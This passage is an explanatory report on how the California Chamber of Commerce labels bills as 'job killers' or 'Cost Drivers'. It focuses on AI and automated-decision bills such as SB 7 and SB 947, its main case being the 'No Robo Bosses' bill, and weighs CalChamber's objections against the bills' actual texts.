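# The California Chamber of Commerce's "job killer" and "cost driver" labels on AI bills

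## What is the "job killer" list, and why is it now called something else?

The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is a statewide business association that lobbies the Legislature and the governor. Every year it publishes a list of the bills it most wants stopped. It called these bills "job killers" from 1997 to 2024 and has called them "Cost Drivers" since April 2025. Most concern matters such as taxes, employment law, liability or climate. In recent years CalChamber has also listed bills on artificial intelligence, including SB 7 of 2025, the "No Robo Bosses" bill on software that helps employers make decisions about workers.

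CalChamber has nearly 12,000 members, which together employ a quarter of California's private-sector workforce. More than two-thirds of them have 100 or fewer employees. Nearly 200 local chambers of commerce are affiliated with it, according to CalChamber's *Membership Profile* (2025). According to CalChamber's *History of the California Chamber of Commerce*, the organisation descends from a State Board of Trade that incorporated in 1890, chiefly to encourage people to move to California, and it took its present name in 1972.

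### What earns a bill the label

The first list, in 1997, had 57 bills. The yearly count in CalChamber's *2024 Job Killer List* (2024) ranges from zero in 2000 to 64 in 1998. In the last ten years of the "job killer" name, CalChamber listed between 18 and 31 bills a year.

In its legislative guide for 2023, CalChamber (2023) gave the purpose as helping lawmakers "focus on the full ramifications of proposed laws", and it named nine factors that had earned bills the label:

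- costly workplace mandates
- barriers to economic development or recovery
- expensive and unnecessary regulation
- higher liability costs
- burdensome requirements that raise the cost of doing business
- growth of government at the expense of business
- criminal penalties for inadvertent errors
- new or higher fees and taxes
- anything that discourages firms from adding workers in California

None of the nine has a threshold, and CalChamber gives no method for estimating how many jobs a bill would eliminate. Only the last is directly about hiring. CalChamber argues in the same guide that the others affect jobs indirectly. A new rule makes goods or services more expensive or worse, customers buy less of them, and the employer, now less competitive, lays people off or stops hiring. "Job killer" referred to the final step of this argument, which mostly began with higher costs.

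CalChamber also wrote that its policy staff were "very judicious" in separating job killers from bills that merely merit opposition. Few bills get the label. Legislators introduced almost 2,400 bills in 2025, and CalChamber (2025) picked out more than three dozen, including some it supported. But the nine factors don't clearly separate job killers from other bills CalChamber opposes, because an unlabeled bill could easily meet several of them too. The distinction seems to rest on the staff's judgment of how bad a bill is.

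### The route of a California bill

A bill begins in its author's house, either the 80-member Assembly (AB numbers) or the 40-member Senate (SB numbers). One or more policy committees consider its substance. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to that house's Appropriations Committee. California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* explains that the committee generally moves any bill above a fairly low cost threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly) to a "suspense file", and twice a year it announces the fate of hundreds of these bills in quick succession. If the committee holds a bill there, the bill is dead for the year, and the chair typically gives no public reason. The committee can also rewrite a bill without the author's consent, according to California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update*, which describes the suspense file as a way to thin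 out bills as well as check costs.

The remaining bills go to the floor, where most need a simple majority of the whole house (41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate). Bills that pass go through the same steps in the second house. If the second house amends a bill, the first must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens.

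A bill that has reached the floor can also wait on the inactive file. According to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, the bill's author may put it there and take it off again, and in the last weeks of a session the leadership may move bills there to get their authors to act sooner. Bringing a bill back requires one day's public notice, according to the California State Assembly's *Glossary*. Sessions last two years, starting in an odd-numbered year, so a bill that stalls in the first year can return in the second as a "two-year bill". Micheli's *Glossary of common California government terms, part I* explains that a bill that misses its deadline in the second year has failed for good.

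The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) shows that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7 in December 2024, that the Assembly amended it four times and passed it on 11 September 2025, and that the Senate concurred the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, and the Legislature did not override the veto.

### How the label works in practice

CalChamber announces a first batch of bills in spring, when much of the year's legislation is still unwritten. When it launched the 2026 list in March, CalChamber (2026) named nine new Cost Drivers and warned that more would follow, partly because legislators had introduced more than 600 bills with only placeholder text. On 6 April it added eleven more, including five AI bills that CalChamber (2026) listed first in its press release, under the heading "Costly Anti-AI Proposals". That brought the list to 26. The two batches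 add up to only 20, so the total must include the six bills left over from 2025.

CalChamber then puts the tag on its letters to legislators. An early example related to the AI bills is AB 701 of 2021, on work quotas in warehouses. CalChamber's *AB 701 (Gonzalez) Warehouse Distribution Centers* (2021) is a "floor alert", a letter timed for a vote of the full house. It went to every member of the Assembly shortly before the vote, under the subject line "OPPOSE/JOB KILLER". Eighteen other groups joined the letter, including associations of grocers, truckers, retailers and growers. In it, CalChamber objects to vague standards, overlapping regulations and the lawsuits it expected to follow. It does not estimate how many jobs the bill would destroy, or argue at any length that it would destroy any. On this evidence, legislators could learn from the label how strongly business groups opposed a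 bill, but rather little about the bill's effect on employment.

Four years later, CalChamber used the same letter format with a different label. AB 1018 of 2025, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required assessments of software used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. On 15 April 2025, CalChamber and twelve other organisations, including the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote to the bill's first policy committee. CalChamber's letter, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), has "COST DRIVER" at the top and "OPPOSE/COST DRIVER" in the subject line. Its opening and closing sentences say the signatories oppose the bill "as a COST DRIVER", where the 2021 letter has "as a JOB KILLER". The signatories sent copies to the governor's legislative office, Bauer-Kahan's office and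 the committee's staff.

CalChamber reissued the letter on 13 August, this time for the Senate Appropriations Committee. By then Bauer-Kahan had dropped the right to opt out of automated decisions and had taken enforcement away from local agencies. CalChamber acknowledged both changes but kept the label because the notices, the right to appeal and most of the auditing rules for developers remained.

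CalChamber can continue its campaign against a tagged bill after the Legislature passes it. Six days after the Senate's final vote on SB 7, CalChamber and its allies sent Newsom a letter, *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), asking him to veto the bill. Reporters may also repeat the label. When SB 7 cleared an Assembly policy committee in June 2025, CalChamber told members in *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025) that the bill was a Cost Driver. Three days later, Webster (2025) opened a report in The Business Journal with the same label.

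CalChamber also removes a tag when amendments take out what it considers the worst parts of a bill, though it often still opposes the rest. CalChamber's *Affordability Agenda* lists 29 bills that carried the Cost Driver tag at some point in 2025, nine of which lost it. CalChamber became neutral on three of those nine and stayed opposed to four. For the other two, it recorded only that the tag had been removed.

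Those removals give a better idea of why a bill gets the label than the published criteria do. In three of the nine cases, amendments had deleted a private right of action, a provision that lets individuals sue over violations. One was SB 766, on car sales. CalChamber removed the label in June, after the right to sue was deleted, but opposed the bill until it was amended again in July. Exposure to lawsuits had made the bill a Cost Driver, and the remaining obligations on dealers were enough only for ordinary opposition.

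The old list worked the same way. In 2024 CalChamber removed the "job killer" tag from AB 2374, a bill on janitorial contractors, after its author dropped a clause that would have made client businesses jointly liable for violations. CalChamber still opposed the amended bill.

CalChamber can remove a tag very late in the legislative process. McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, another bill on automated decisions in employment. According to CalChamber's *2026 Cost Drivers* (2026), amendments on 21 August, ten days before the Legislature's deadline, narrowed the bill to decisions on discipline and dismissal. CalChamber removed the tag but kept opposing the bill, which the governor then signed.

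### The change of April 2025

CalChamber retired the "job killer" name on 2 April 2025 and replaced it with the Affordability Agenda, a yearly publication with two lists: Cost Drivers, which CalChamber opposes because it expects them to raise costs for businesses and consumers, and Cost Cutters, which it supports because it expects them to lower costs. The first batch had 22 Cost Drivers. CalChamber removed the label from one of them, a corporate tax bill, the next day because the bill's author had turned it into a bill on another subject.

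Jennifer Barrera, CalChamber's president, presented the change as a widening of scope. In the announcement (CalChamber, 2025), she said the old list had served the organisation well for more than 25 years, but that its "focus must no longer be limited to legislation that just impacts jobs". She also cited the 2024 election, which she said had shown that affordability was foremost in Californians' minds. CalChamber has continued to poll on affordability. The 2026 edition of its *Affordability Agenda* reports that 59% of respondents thought policies made in Sacramento raised costs and made life harder, while 19% thought they reduced costs.

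CalChamber presented the agenda as a continuation of its earlier lists. The announcement's subheading reads "Rebrands Job Killer title", and a year later CalChamber described the agenda as building on the legacy of those lists. CalChamber did not attribute the change to dissatisfaction with results, and the same announcement credits the job killer list with a success rate of more than 93%. The half of the agenda that lists bills CalChamber supports also had a predecessor, a list of "job creator" bills that CalChamber had kept since 2008.

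Proposals carried over from the old list to the new one, too. SB 1154 of 2024, by Senator Melissa Hurtado, would have banned pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, and CalChamber labeled it a job killer. In 2025, Hurtado introduced SB 295. CalChamber described its central ban in nearly the same words, warned again of a chilling effect on business, and labeled it a Cost Driver. A tax on digital advertising and a near-total ban on the chemicals known as PFAS also moved from one list to the other.

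The criteria for inclusion changed less than Barrera's explanation suggests. CalChamber now says it selects bills by their economic impact and by the costs or savings that would reach Californian households. But the job killer criteria also included liability, regulation and the cost of doing business, and CalChamber still introduces the Cost Drivers as bills that will "decimate California's economic and job growth". The larger change is in who the bills are supposed to hurt, which shifted from workers who might be laid off to the far bigger group of shoppers who might pay more.

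### SB 7 and the meaning of "automated decision system"

SB 7 was in that first batch of April 2025, so CalChamber tagged it a Cost Driver from the start and never formally called it a job killer. The same is true of every other AI bill it tagged in 2025 and 2026. People who call these bills "job killers" are loosely using the old name for the same practice. The confusion is understandable, because CalChamber's own fact sheet still links to "Job Killer Bills" just below the 2026 Affordability Agenda. CalChamber did label one earlier AI bill, SB 1154, a job killer, listing it in 2024 under the heading "Artificial Intelligence".

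SB 7, SB 947 and AB 1018 all regulate automated decision systems (ADS). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), describes these systems as typically using AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces a person's judgment. One example is software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter. AB 1018's definition is similar but covers only systems that materially affect people, and it expressly excludes everyday tools such as spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases.

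Much of the dispute over these bills is about the word "assist". Few people would dispute that a system makes a decision when it replaces human judgment by rejecting applicants on its own, but a system that assists might only give one piece of information to a manager who then decides. In its April letter on AB 1018, CalChamber argued that the word was vague enough to cover a keyword search of résumés, or the calendar a business checks before offering someone an interview. It wanted the bill limited to high-risk systems that make the final decision with no person involved.

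## Which AI bills were labelled, and which were opposed without a label?

From 2022 to 2026, CalChamber labeled 19 bills on AI or closely related software, two as job killers and 17 as cost drivers. It opposed many other AI bills without a label, including California's two best-known attempts to regulate developers of the most powerful models.

The total of 19 depends on what counts as an AI bill. It includes bills that mainly regulate AI by name, or software that monitors people, helps make decisions about them or helps set prices. It excludes general antitrust, privacy and tax bills, even though some would have affected AI companies. A few bills on surveillance and discounts are borderline because they regulate data collection as much as what software does with the data. The table includes AB 701, on warehouse quotas, as a forerunner, but the total does not. CalChamber's *2023 Job Killer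 List* (2023) contains no AI bill.

Most of the outcomes below come from CalChamber's own lists.

| Bill | Label | What it would have done | CalChamber's objection | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 701 | Job killer, 2021 | Regulate work quotas in warehouses | Vague standards, lawsuits | Signed (tag removed) |
| AB 1651 | Job killer, 2022 | Restrict worker data and electronic monitoring | Unworkable rules, excessive fines | Withdrawn from committee |
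| SB 1154 | Job killer, 2024 | Ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data | Collusion is already illegal | Died in Senate Judiciary |
| SB 7 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Regulate automated decisions about workers | Impractical duties, penalties | Vetoed |
| AB 1018 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Require assessments of software used in important decisions | Liability, costs passed to consumers | Failed at the end of the 2026 session |
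| AB 1221 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Require notice of new workplace surveillance tools | So broad that it covers emails | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
| AB 1331 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Bar surveillance of workers in off-duty areas | Would effectively ban security tools | Signed in 2026 (tag removed) |
| AB 325 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Restrict shared pricing algorithms | New definitions in antitrust law | Signed (tag removed) |
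| AB 446 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Restrict discounts based on personal data | Burdens loyalty programs | Senate inactive file, September 2025 (tag removed) |
| SB 259 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Restrict the data used to set online prices | Costly changes, fewer discounts | Signed in 2026 as a bill on mail ballots |
| SB 295 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data | Uncertainty, liability | Failed on the Assembly floor |
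| SB 384 | Cost Driver, 2025 | Restrict software that helps set prices or supply | Fewer discounts | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
| SB 947 | Cost Driver, 2026 | Regulate automated decisions about workers | Impractical duties, penalties | Signed (tag removed) |
| SB 951 | Cost Driver, 2026 | Extend layoff notices to technology's effects on staffing | Third parties could file claims | Signed (tag removed) |
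| AB 1898 | Cost Driver, 2026 | Require notice of workplace technology | Too many notices, a veto for workers | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
| AB 1979 | Cost Driver, 2026 | Restrict AI in care that needs professional judgment | Would affect almost all health care | Signed (tag removed) |
| AB 2027 | Cost Driver, 2026 | Restrict the development of workplace technology, by CalChamber's account | Would effectively stop such development | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
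| AB 2564 | Cost Driver, 2026 | Limit the forms of discount that businesses may offer | Lawsuits over ordinary discounts | Apparently stalled on the Senate floor |
| AB 2575 | Cost Driver, 2026 | Require disclosure of AI tools to health workers, and assign liability | Unworkable duties and liability | Vetoed |
| SB 1011 | Cost Driver, 2026 | Restrict utilities' automated decision systems | Would hamper grids and emergency response | Senate inactive file |

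### Management and surveillance of workers

Eight of the 19 bills are about technology that employers use on their workers. The earliest was AB 1651 of 2022, the Workplace Technology Accountability Act, by Assemblymember Ash Kalra. Under the bill, employers could collect, store or analyze data about a worker only when "strictly necessary" for one of seven permitted purposes. Electronic monitoring had to meet the same test and be the least invasive means available. The bill also barred employers from hiring, promoting, disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on electronic monitoring. They needed "independent corroboration", which the bill did not define.

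Assemblymember Ash Kalra's office described the data rule more mildly, as a reasonable restriction to information that served a legitimate business need and was relevant to the job. The bill would also have given workers notice of monitoring and a way to complain to the state Labor Commissioner, and required impact assessments for tools with a higher risk of bias.

CalChamber argued that the bill would reduce the privacy it was meant to protect. If a worker sent a personal email from a work account, the employer might have to read it to see whether it served a permitted purpose, and then delete it or risk a $20,000 fine. Deleting messages, CalChamber added, could also destroy evidence of sexual harassment or unpaid wages. It said the rule on monitoring might prevent an employer from disciplining a worker whom a security camera had recorded committing a crime, or from promoting one whose tracked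 output consistently met its targets.

The email example is rather strained because it assumes that the test applied to each message separately. CalChamber itself wrote only that the bill "seems to" require this, and the test could have applied to the email system as a whole. The camera example is better because footage may be the only evidence of a theft, and without a definition of corroboration, employers could not know what else they needed.

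AB 1651 had passed the Assembly's labor committee 5–2 when CalChamber labelled it a job killer in April 2022. Six days later, its author, Kalra, took it off the privacy committee's agenda. The bill then missed the 29 April deadline for policy committees and, because 2022 was the second year of the session, could not carry over to 2023. CalChamber headlined its report "CalChamber Tags Job Killer; Author Cancels Bill Hearing", which suggests but does not state that the label led to the cancellation.

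Kalra instead said that talks with the bill's sponsors, stakeholders and the committee had shown that a complex issue needed more time, and he did not mention the label. Both accounts could be true, since CalChamber was presumably one of the stakeholders. But CalChamber had also sent legislators a detailed letter, and Kalra had to decide within days anyway because the deadline was so close. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the label itself decided the outcome.

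CalChamber sponsored or co-sponsored a bill on electronic monitoring, AB 2568, according to its final status report for 2024 (CalChamber, 2024). The bill would have required employers with at least 250 workers in California to tell those workers about electronic monitoring. Employers could have withheld the notice if they reasonably believed it would compromise an investigation, and only the state's labor standards agency could have enforced the rule. The bill also missed its deadline.

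In 2025, CalChamber labelled SB 7 and two surveillance bills, AB 1221 and AB 1331. In July 2026, CalChamber (2026) was still describing AB 1331 as effectively prohibiting workplace surveillance technology, including security cameras and anti-theft devices. That is hard to reconcile with LA Chamber's *California State Legislature Legislation Tracker* (2025), which summarizes the bill as a ban on monitoring workers in off-duty areas, with a penalty of $500 per employee for each violation. The LA Chamber also opposed the bill and had joined CalChamber's coalition letter. CalChamber may have had an earlier draft in mind, but legislators who relied on its description would have thought the bill much broader than it was.

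The four worker bills of 2026 were SB 947, SB 951, AB 1898 and AB 2027. SB 951 extended rules like those in Cal/WARN, the state law on advance notice of mass layoffs, to technology's effects on hiring and staffing. AB 1898 would have required employers to notify workers about the technology they used. CalChamber argued that this would give every employee and contractor a veto over new tools.

CalChamber's most sweeping objection was to AB 2027, by Assemblymember Chris Ward. In its entry, CalChamber claims that the bill would "effectively prohibit creating or improving technology used in the workplace", from simple scheduling tools to life-saving technology in health care. The entry does not mention any provision that would have this effect, explain what an employer or a developer would have to do, or estimate the cost. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on 14 May, less than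 six weeks after CalChamber had tagged it.

### Automated decisions in general

AB 1018 was Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's third attempt to regulate automated decisions. She had introduced AB 331 in 2023 and AB 2930 in 2024, both of which required impact assessments to detect discrimination. CalChamber opposed both without a label. AB 2930 reached the Senate floor but went to the inactive file on the last day of the 2024 session.

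A few months later, CalChamber's *Automated Decision-Making Tools* (2025) set out what any such bill would need at a minimum:

- a manageable scope, limited to high-risk uses and mindful of small businesses
- confidentiality for impact assessments, so that they do not become material for lawsuits
- no additional duties, such as individual notices, opt-outs or rights to appeal
- a single enforcer, the attorney general, with no private right to sue
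- precedence over rules from local governments and state agencies

CalChamber argued that California already bans discrimination, whether a person or a program makes the decision. It said an assessment might help a business find bias, but an opt-out doesn't make a tool fairer and could be absurd in an emergency room. It also argued that a lender could not explain to every applicant how a tool had calculated their credit score.

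CalChamber's argument is weakest on notice, which it treated as unrelated to preventing discrimination. People usually enforce anti-discrimination law by complaining, and an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has little reason to complain about it. Notice may therefore be what makes the existing law usable.

AB 1018 did not meet several of these conditions, even after Bauer-Kahan amended it in 2025. The Assembly passed the bill 50–16 in June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11–2 in July (CalChamber 2025). It went to the Senate inactive file on 13 September. It came off the file on 21 August 2026 but did not advance before the session ended.

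It isn't clear why CalChamber labelled the third bill but not the second, AB 2930. AB 2930 also had opt-outs and notices, and it carried penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. Perhaps AB 2930's progress had made the threat more serious, or perhaps such a bill fit better on a list about consumer costs than on one about jobs. But CalChamber left a similar bill, SB 420, unlabelled in 2025. SB 420 also required impact assessments of automated decision systems, and CalChamber again objected that the bill was not limited to high-risk systems.

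### Pricing algorithms

Seven of the bills are about prices. SB 1154, SB 295 and AB 325 concern software that draws on competitors' nonpublic data, which could let rivals keep prices high without speaking to each other. AB 446, SB 259 and AB 2564 concern the use of data to tailor prices or discounts to particular customers, often called surveillance pricing. SB 384 was broader and, according to CalChamber, would have effectively banned technology that helps businesses set prices or manage supply.

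CalChamber again relied on existing law in opposing SB 1154, a bill on the use of competitors' data in pricing algorithms. Its entry called the bill "wholly unnecessary" because collusion is already illegal. It also objected that the attorney general could demand reports on a company's pricing algorithms without suspecting the company of wrongdoing. The first objection is weaker, because existing law is most useful when there is an agreement to prove and is harder to apply when competitors have merely bought the same software.

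On personalized prices, CalChamber presented itself as defending discounts. It warned that SB 259 would prohibit businesses from using "any input data" to set prices, a ban that, taken literally, would rule out almost any price. In August 2026, amendments replaced the bill's contents with rules on vote-by-mail ballots. CalChamber then described the removed text much more narrowly, as "surveillance pricing provisions".

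AB 2564, by the same author as AB 446, reached the Senate floor in June 2026. CalChamber's *Cost Drivers Fail to Move; Cost Cutters Still Alive* (2026) links to a later article about a Cost Driver bill that would have banned surveillance pricing but did not reach the governor. That article's summary gives no bill number, but its references to personalized discounts and loyalty programs fit AB 2564.

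### Health care, utilities and the April 2026 additions

On 6 April 2026, CalChamber labelled five more AI bills: AB 2027 and SB 951 on workplaces, AB 1979 and AB 2575 on health care, and SB 1011 on utilities. The health care bills were the first on medical AI that it had labelled. In the announcement, CalChamber wrote that the five bills would "overregulate and possibly ban" useful AI tools.

The word "ban" fits AB 1979 best. As late as May, CalChamber still said the bill would prohibit AI tools in any health care activity involving professional judgment, which it thought would affect essentially every interaction with a patient. AB 2575 would have required health facilities to tell workers about AI tools on request. CalChamber objected mainly that facilities and developers would bear all the liability when a patient was harmed. SB 1011, by Senator McNerney, who also wrote SB 7, covered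 the automated systems that utilities use to manage their networks. CalChamber warned that the bill would interfere with tools already in wide use, including some for emergencies.

Barrera, CalChamber's president, argued that the five bills would worsen the affordability crisis by weakening industries that pay billions of dollars in taxes. This is an odd argument to make against these bills, because she seems to have meant technology companies, and the bills mostly regulated the employers, hospitals and utilities that buy from them. Stricter rules for customers could reduce sales of AI tools, and therefore tax revenue, but the announcement includes no estimate of either effect.

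### Bills opposed without a label

CalChamber led a coalition against SB 1047 of 2024 but never called it a job killer, although the argument about tax revenue would have suited that bill better. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, to follow a written safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely.

CalChamber strongly opposed the bill but did not label it. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, and called for a national approach instead. That August, CalChamber (2024) also publicized criticism from a well-known computer scientist, a senior Democrat in Congress and academics at several California universities. After Newsom vetoed the bill, CalChamber's *2025 California Business Issues* (2025) repeated that the issues it raised were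 global and needed federal solutions.

CalChamber could easily have justified labelling SB 1047 a job killer. It complained that the bill would create "untenable levels of liability", and higher liability was one of the published reasons for using the label. Its argument about which government should regulate AI doesn't fit well on a list about jobs.

CalChamber's rankings suggest that it did not simply label its highest-priority bills. Its status reports list bills in order of priority within each subject. In the 2024 privacy and cybersecurity section, SB 1047 ranks first and AB 2930 second, while SB 1154, the section's only job killer, ranks fifth. SB 1154 had died early in the year, which may have lowered its place in a report written after the session. But the equivalent report by CalChamber (2025) also ranks SB 384, a Cost Driver that survived until late August, below three unlabelled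 AI bills, one of which had stalled in May.

SB 53 of 2025, Wiener's next bill on frontier models, met with milder opposition. It covered large developers, protected employees who reported risks and let the attorney general seek penalties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded CalChamber's position as "oppose unless amended", meaning CalChamber would drop its opposition if the bill's author made certain changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to recent amendments. SB 53 isn't among the 18 privacy and cybersecurity bills listed in CalChamber's final report for 2025. Newsom approved the bill on 29 September (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

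CalChamber opposed other rules for developers outright, but again without a label. AB 412 would have made developers of generative AI document the copyrighted works in their training data, which CalChamber called technically infeasible and especially hard on startups. The bill was still awaiting a hearing in Senate Appropriations in July 2026. AB 1064 would have banned certain chatbots and other AI systems for children. CalChamber argued that its vague definitions would also affect AI tools for adults, and Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 243, which CalChamber also opposed. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, describes SB 243's limits as weaker than AB 1064's in its *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose in some cases that they are not human and to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide. CalChamber said that both AB 1064 and SB 243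 let individuals sue. It had dropped its labels from several other bills after that provision was removed, but the provision evidently wasn't enough to earn these two bills a label.

CalChamber's labels went to rules for businesses that use AI. All 19 labelled bills affect employers, sellers, hospitals, utilities or other users of software. A few also cover developers, but none is mainly about frontier models. This may be because most CalChamber members are small firms that might buy software for hiring or pricing, while very few could ever train a frontier model. Rules for users would affect far more members, and it is easier to argue that such rules raise prices in shops.

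Many bills regulating businesses that use AI got no label, however. One was AB 1609 of 2026, on customer service chatbots. It would have affected businesses in many industries, and CalChamber predicted "significant costs to businesses and consumers", which is close to the definition of a Cost Driver. AB 1883 of 2026, on emotion recognition and other workplace surveillance, also got no label, although CalChamber had labelled AB 1221, by the same author, Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, a Cost Driver a year earlier. CalChamber made much the same objection to both of Bryan's bills, that they were broad enough to cover ordinary security cameras.

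## Why did CalChamber oppose the "No Robo Bosses" bills, and how was it answered?

CalChamber mainly objected that SB 7, a bill meant to stop machines from firing people, would also regulate ordinary office software. Governor Newsom largely agreed when he vetoed it. He signed its successor, SB 947, after amendments met most of CalChamber's specific objections. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills, which in California means it proposed and campaigned for them.

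### What SB 7 required

Most of SB 7's duties applied to any employer that used an ADS for "employment-related decisions", which included decisions on pay, schedules, evaluations, task assignments and dismissal. The final text, published by the California Legislature, required employers to keep a list of all their systems and notify every worker a system would foreseeably affect. Employers also had to tell job applicants if they used an ADS in hiring, though an automatic reply or a line in the job posting was enough.

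Stricter rules applied to discipline, dismissal and "deactivation", which means cutting off a gig worker's access to an app. Suppose a call center buys software that scores its agents by the number of calls they handle and recommends dismissing those who miss a quota. Under SB 7, this would have happened:

1. At least 30 days before first using the software, the company sends each agent a separate notice in plain language. The notice explains which decisions the software may affect, what data it uses, who made it, what the quota is and what may happen to agents who miss it.
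2. The software flags an agent. The company can't dismiss her on the score alone. If the score is the main reason, a person must review it and gather any other relevant information, such as her manager's evaluations or her personnel file.
3. If the company dismisses her, it tells her in writing, at the same time, that it used an ADS and whom she can contact.
4. She can ask for a copy of the last 12 months of her own data that the software mainly used.
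5. If the company skips any of this, the state Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case, and the company faces a $500 civil penalty.

The review in the second step was fairly weak. The reviewer had to compile other information "if any", and the bill didn't require the company to drop the score if that information contradicted it. If the score was only a minor reason for the dismissal, the company didn't have to give the agent a review or the notice in the third step.

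Earlier versions of the bill would have given workers the right to appeal decisions, correct their data and sue their employers. They also covered the companies that sell these systems and banned using software to predict workers' behavior. The Assembly removed all of these provisions, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025).

### Does the definition catch ordinary software?

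Shortly before the final votes, CalChamber complained in *Vague, Broad Definitions Plague Bills to Regulate AI* (2025) that SB 7 applied to any employment-related decision "no matter how minor". This was wrong, because the bill covered only decisions that "materially" affected a worker's pay, hours, tasks or other conditions. Its definition of an ADS also excluded everyday tools, as AB 1018's did. McNerney took the ADS definition from AB 2885, a 2024 law that set common definitions for AI legislation, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026).

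CalChamber still had a good point about the notices. The bill listed work schedules and the assignment of work among the decisions it covered, so a café that used software to recommend shifts would probably have had to notify its staff. McNerney could have used the narrower term "high-risk" ADS, which state law defines as one that helps make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). SB 7 used the wider category for everything.

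The breadth mattered much less for discipline and dismissal, because the duty to review applied only when an employer relied primarily on the software. A manager who glanced at a productivity report before firing someone for theft would not have had that duty.

### Small employers, penalties and lawsuits

CalChamber was right that SB 7 covered employers of every size, whereas Cal/WARN, the state law on mass layoffs, applies only to employers with at least 75 workers. McNerney and the unions didn't respond to this point in the arguments that the legislative committees printed. They could have said that an employer without such software had no duties under the bill, and that a faulty score does the same harm to a worker at a small firm. But a small firm would have had to write much the same notices as a large one for far fewer workers.

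Two of CalChamber's objections were out of date by the time legislators cast their final vote. In a letter of 2 September, its coalition warned that workers could "correct" their own records, for instance by changing every entry that showed them clocking in late. CalChamber also objected to the private right of action, which allowed private lawsuits. The final text of 5 September contained neither right, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed both objections when the bill came up for its last vote. The coalition may well have been right when it wrote, since the Assembly amended the bill that same day and again three days later. The final text was also confusing, because it still required employers to send workers a notice describing their right to "access and correct" data, though it no longer gave them a right to correct it.

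The Assembly had changed the remaining penalty from $500 per violation to a flat $500. The Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor could also seek punitive damages and attorney's fees in court, but workers could not bring such cases themselves. CalChamber kept its label on SB 7, though it dropped the label from some other bills that had lost a private right of action.

The available estimates are of costs to the state. The Assembly Appropriations Committee reported, in figures reprinted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, that the Labor Commissioner expected to spend at least $603,000 on enforcement in the first year and $570,000 a year after that, assuming no more than a few dozen complaints a year. The committee thought that number of complaints was probably too low for a state with nearly 17 million workers, and suggested that the cost might reach millions of dollars.

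The committee also considered what the state would spend as an employer. It didn't know how many agencies used an ADS, so it gave the example of ten agencies each hiring two more people at $150,000 a person, which would cost $3 million a year. That figure depends entirely on the assumptions, and the committee's reasoning included work on appeals, although the final bill no longer contained a right to appeal. For SB 947, a fiscal analysis by the California Legislature (2026) used the responsible department's estimates for similar bills to conclude that administration would cost at least millions of dollars a year.

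None of these figures covers private employers. CalChamber's coalition wrote that SB 947 would "drive up costs for consumers and employers", but the committees printed no figure from the coalition, which is a large gap in the case for calling a bill a Cost Driver.

### Do existing laws already cover the problem?

CalChamber's argument that California already bans discrimination applied to these bills too, and by late 2025 the state also had new rules on automated systems. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, notes that the state's Civil Rights Council has regulated automated systems in employment since 1 October 2025. The state privacy agency adopted its own rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Uber and Lyft, which also opposed SB 947, told senators that these rules were among the strictest in the country and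 that the bill would duplicate them.

Some businesses did face overlapping rules. SB 7 let employers who followed its notice rules ignore similar notice rules in other state laws, but businesses under the California Consumer Privacy Act also had to follow the privacy agency's rules. The Senate labor committee's staff asked McNerney whether anyone had identified gaps in those rules that SB 947 would fill.

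Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, took the opposite view after the signing. She told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there were "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management. This is an exaggeration, since the same center had welcomed the privacy act in 2023 for giving workers basic rights over their workplace data.

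A better answer to CalChamber is that discrimination law doesn't cover plain mistakes. The Senate labor committee described a Mr. Diallo, whose company's computer system ended his three-year contract because a laid-off manager had never renewed it. Security escorted him out, his new manager couldn't stop the process, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company worked out what had happened. Nobody had discriminated against him, and a person checking the decision would probably have caught the error.

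SB 7 might not have helped him, though. The bill covered systems derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, a definition CalChamber considered far too broad. Software that locks people out when a contract expires may need none of these techniques, so the committee's most vivid example of firing by machine could have fallen outside the bill.

### Would employers give up useful tools?

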